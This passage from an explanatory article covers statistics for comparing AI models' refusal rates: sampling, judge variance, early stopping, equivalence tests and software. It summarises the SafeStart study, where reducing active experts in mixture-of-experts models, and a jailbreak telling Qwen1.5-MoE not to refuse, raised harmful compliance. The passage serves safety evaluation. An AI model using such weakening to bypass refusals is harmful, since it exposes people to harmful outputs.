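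The derivation assumes that new prompts take no work to write, but a good harmful prompt can take an expert an hour. If writing a prompt takes as much work as collecting c answers, the best number of answers per prompt is √(c × within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance). This is rarely a whole number, so the evaluator has to compare the whole numbers on either side. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance ratio is 0.25, and two answers per prompt are better than one only if writing a prompt takes more work than collecting eight answers.

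When the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of prompts, repeats also help show how much the results vary between runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that one run per task can give exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't tell that it is right without knowing whether another run would have agreed. With a budget of 1,100 outputs for 880 coding tasks, they ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. Compared with choosing runs at random, this gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

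The judge can matter more than either prompts or repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divided the variance of an average safety score among its sources, using three judge models and 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance, disagreements over particular answers for another 17%, and variation across repeated labels for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49% compared with one of each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, so adding questions was more useful.

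These shares apply to one model's average score. If a judge is equally strict with two models, it shifts both rates, and much of that error cancels when the models are compared. Disagreements between judges over particular answers may not cancel, so adding a second judge still helps more than collecting a second answer to every prompt.

For the pooled comparison, 155 prompts have about the same power whether they are split into five categories or 31, if the discordance rate is the same. A few large categories are far better than many small ones for drawing conclusions about single categories.

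Equal numbers of prompts per category are a sensible default unless earlier data are plentiful. An evaluator might instead move prompts towards categories where the models disagree. Replacing the six violence prompts in the running example with six from the other categories would add about three discordant pairs. But the new mix would change the average risk difference, and small pilots don't reliably show where the models disagree. Allocating prompts in proportion to each category's observed variation would give violence none. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of allocation, when based on a small pilot, can be less efficient than equal shares.

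### Stopping early

Some evaluators send prompts in batches, test after each batch and stop as soon as the result is significant. Each look gives chance another opportunity. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, and the 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* give the overall false-alarm rate when researchers test accumulating data at the 5% level:

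| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Testing repeatedly without limit as results come in makes a false alarm certain. The exact paired test starts with a lower false-alarm rate, but repeated testing raises it in the same way. A single test after 12 discordant pairs has a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, while testing after every discordant pair up to the twelfth raises the rate to 7.1%.

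The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts before collecting data and test once. An evaluator who plans to test five times as the data come in can instead use a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for each test. Wetterslev and colleagues note that this is usually stricter than necessary, because later tests reuse the earlier data.

Other methods remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. They use *confidence sequences*, intervals wide enough to keep their stated coverage over all sample sizes at once. The corresponding tests use *e-values*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no difference.

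The gambler starts with 1 and stakes half of the current total on each discordant pair, betting that A refused. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the models do not differ, the game is fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After ten wins and two losses, the total is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4, which is below 20, although a single planned test on the same pairs gives a p-value of 0.039. But the betting method lets the evaluator stop at any time. If A had refused in each of the first eight discordant pairs, the total would have reached 25.6, and the evaluator could have stopped there.

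*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian alternative from the UK AI Security Institute, released in August 2026 as the software package optstop. After each batch, optstop fits a partial-pooling model and calculates a *credible interval*, the range that contains the true rate with a stated probability under the model. It stops when the interval is narrow enough (by default, when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide) or when the width has almost stopped shrinking.

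When the estimated rate is below 1%, the package treats the interval as five times wider than it is, to give rare successes more chance to appear. The rule does not apply near 100%, so an evaluator looking for rare compliance should score compliance, not refusal, as 1.

Pilditch tested the package on nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten answers each. The package removed 57% to 97% of the planned answers and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. It can remove fewer answers from evaluations with fewer items or repeats. At a refusal rate of 80%, a 97% interval five points wide requires about 1,200 independent answers, so an evaluation with 30 prompts would never reach the default target.

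The case for Bayesian stopping is that its conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that, for one common Bayesian measure of evidence, this holds only under specific conditions. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The package is useful for reducing the number of repeated answers in a large evaluation, but it does not control the false-alarm rate when comparing two models.

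### Supporting a claim of no difference

To support a claim that two models refuse equally often, the evaluator chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap that would not matter, and checks whether the data rule out a larger gap. This takes two one-sided tests, one in each direction. If each test uses a 5% threshold, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. A *non-inferiority* claim, such as "the new version complies with harmful requests no more than three points more often", needs only one of these tests.

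Showing that two refusal rates are equivalent takes many prompts. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 8.6 × d ÷ (margin)² prompts, where d is the discordance rate. With a discordance rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, that is roughly 950 prompts.

The *Tango interval* suits small paired samples. Like Wilson's method for one rate, it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate gap. For A and B, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 47 points. The method still gives a usable interval when there are no discordant pairs, whereas the simplest formula gives one of zero width. The 90% limits are then ±2.71 ÷ (n + 2.71), or ±8.3 points for two models that agree on all 30 prompts. Supporting a three-point margin takes at least 88 prompts, even if the models never disagree.

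### SafeStart as a reporting example

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, November 2026) combines most of these steps. It tests mixture-of-experts models, which process each piece of text with a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Using fewer experts makes a model faster, and the study tested whether it also weakens refusal.

One study sent the same 472 harmful requests to each model with and without the reduction. Seven models and three ways of presenting the requests gave 21 planned comparisons. For each comparison, the study ran an exact McNemar test on the requests whose label had changed and reported a Tango interval. It applied Holm's correction across all 21 tests. It treated a change as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay entirely within three percentage points of zero.

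Harmful compliance by Qwen1.5-MoE rose from 46.6% to 65.0% under a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse. The change turned 101 answers from safe to harmful, and the net rise of 87 implies that 14 went the other way. The researchers also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order. The net change never exceeded 2.75 points across 84 comparisons, so a margin much below three points is hard to defend.

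Human labels changed the size of the results. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the rise was 18.4 points with the main automated judge but 13.6 when people counted only clearly harmful answers. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise shrank from a statistically significant 6.6 points to 2.5 (p = 0.088).

Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they fixed the list of 21 tests and the margin only after running the first two models, which appear to have included Qwen1.5-MoE, the model with the largest rise. This weakens the claim that the tests were planned. Their later result for that model, a rise of 21.4 points on 889 new requests, is stronger evidence because they wrote down the full analysis before generating any answers.

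The researchers tested their remedy, SafeStart, on the same new requests. SafeStart uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight pieces of the answer. On two of three models, it was non-inferior to the original model by a margin of three points. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, harmful compliance still rose by 2.6 points, which is inside the margin, but the interval extended beyond it, so the researchers did not claim non-inferiority there.

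### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to check a small comparison, with entries for the running example. For these entries, we assume that the evaluator planned one overall test and that a person labelled every answer.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Raw counts for each category and model | Violence 6 and 6 of 6, cybercrime 5 and 3, fraud 4 and 2, harassment 6 and 4, misinformation 3 and 1 |
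| Discordant pairs in each direction | Only A refused 10, only B refused 2 |
| Pooled effect on both scales | Risk difference 27 points (4 to 46); paired odds ratio 5.0 (1.07 to 47) |
| Uninformative categories | Violence, where both models refused everything |
| Unit of analysis | The prompt, with one answer from each model |
| Planned and unplanned tests | Planned: one mid-p test on all 30 prompts (p = 0.022). Unplanned: any test of a single category |
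| Sample size and stopping rule | 30 prompts, fixed in advance; minimum detectable effect 32 points |
| Judge and its accuracy | One person, unaware of which model wrote each answer; a second person's agreement on a random sample, separately for A and B |

Publishing the label for every prompt as well lets readers rerun the analysis with a different test or a different grouping of categories.

### Software

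*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library, released in July 2026, that takes a table with one row per item. The library calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, runs McNemar's test (exact below 25 discordant pairs) and applies Holm's correction. It also resamples whole clusters when a prompt has several answers. Chandrahas used it on published MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

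The library can split results by category, but its description doesn't mention Mantel-Haenszel pooling, a homogeneity test, the Tango interval, an equivalence test or a correction for judge errors. Its standard power calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, which gives about 290 prompts for refusal rates of 80% and 70%, compared with 155 from the paired calculation above. A simulation option allows for correlated answers.

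Other programs fill most of the gaps:

| Step | Software |
|---|---|
| Power of a paired test | G*Power |
| Mid-p McNemar test | Excel and seven statistical packages, with instructions from Fagerland and colleagues |
| Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio and Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test | `mantelhaen.test` in R, which also has an exact version; `StratifiedTable` in the Python library statsmodels |
| Breslow-Day test with Tarone's correction | `StratifiedTable` in statsmodels |
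| Tango interval, including the 90% version for equivalence | `scoreci.mp` in the R package PropCIs |
| Correction for judge errors | evalstats, for at least 50 judged items |
| Stopping when estimates are precise enough | optstop |
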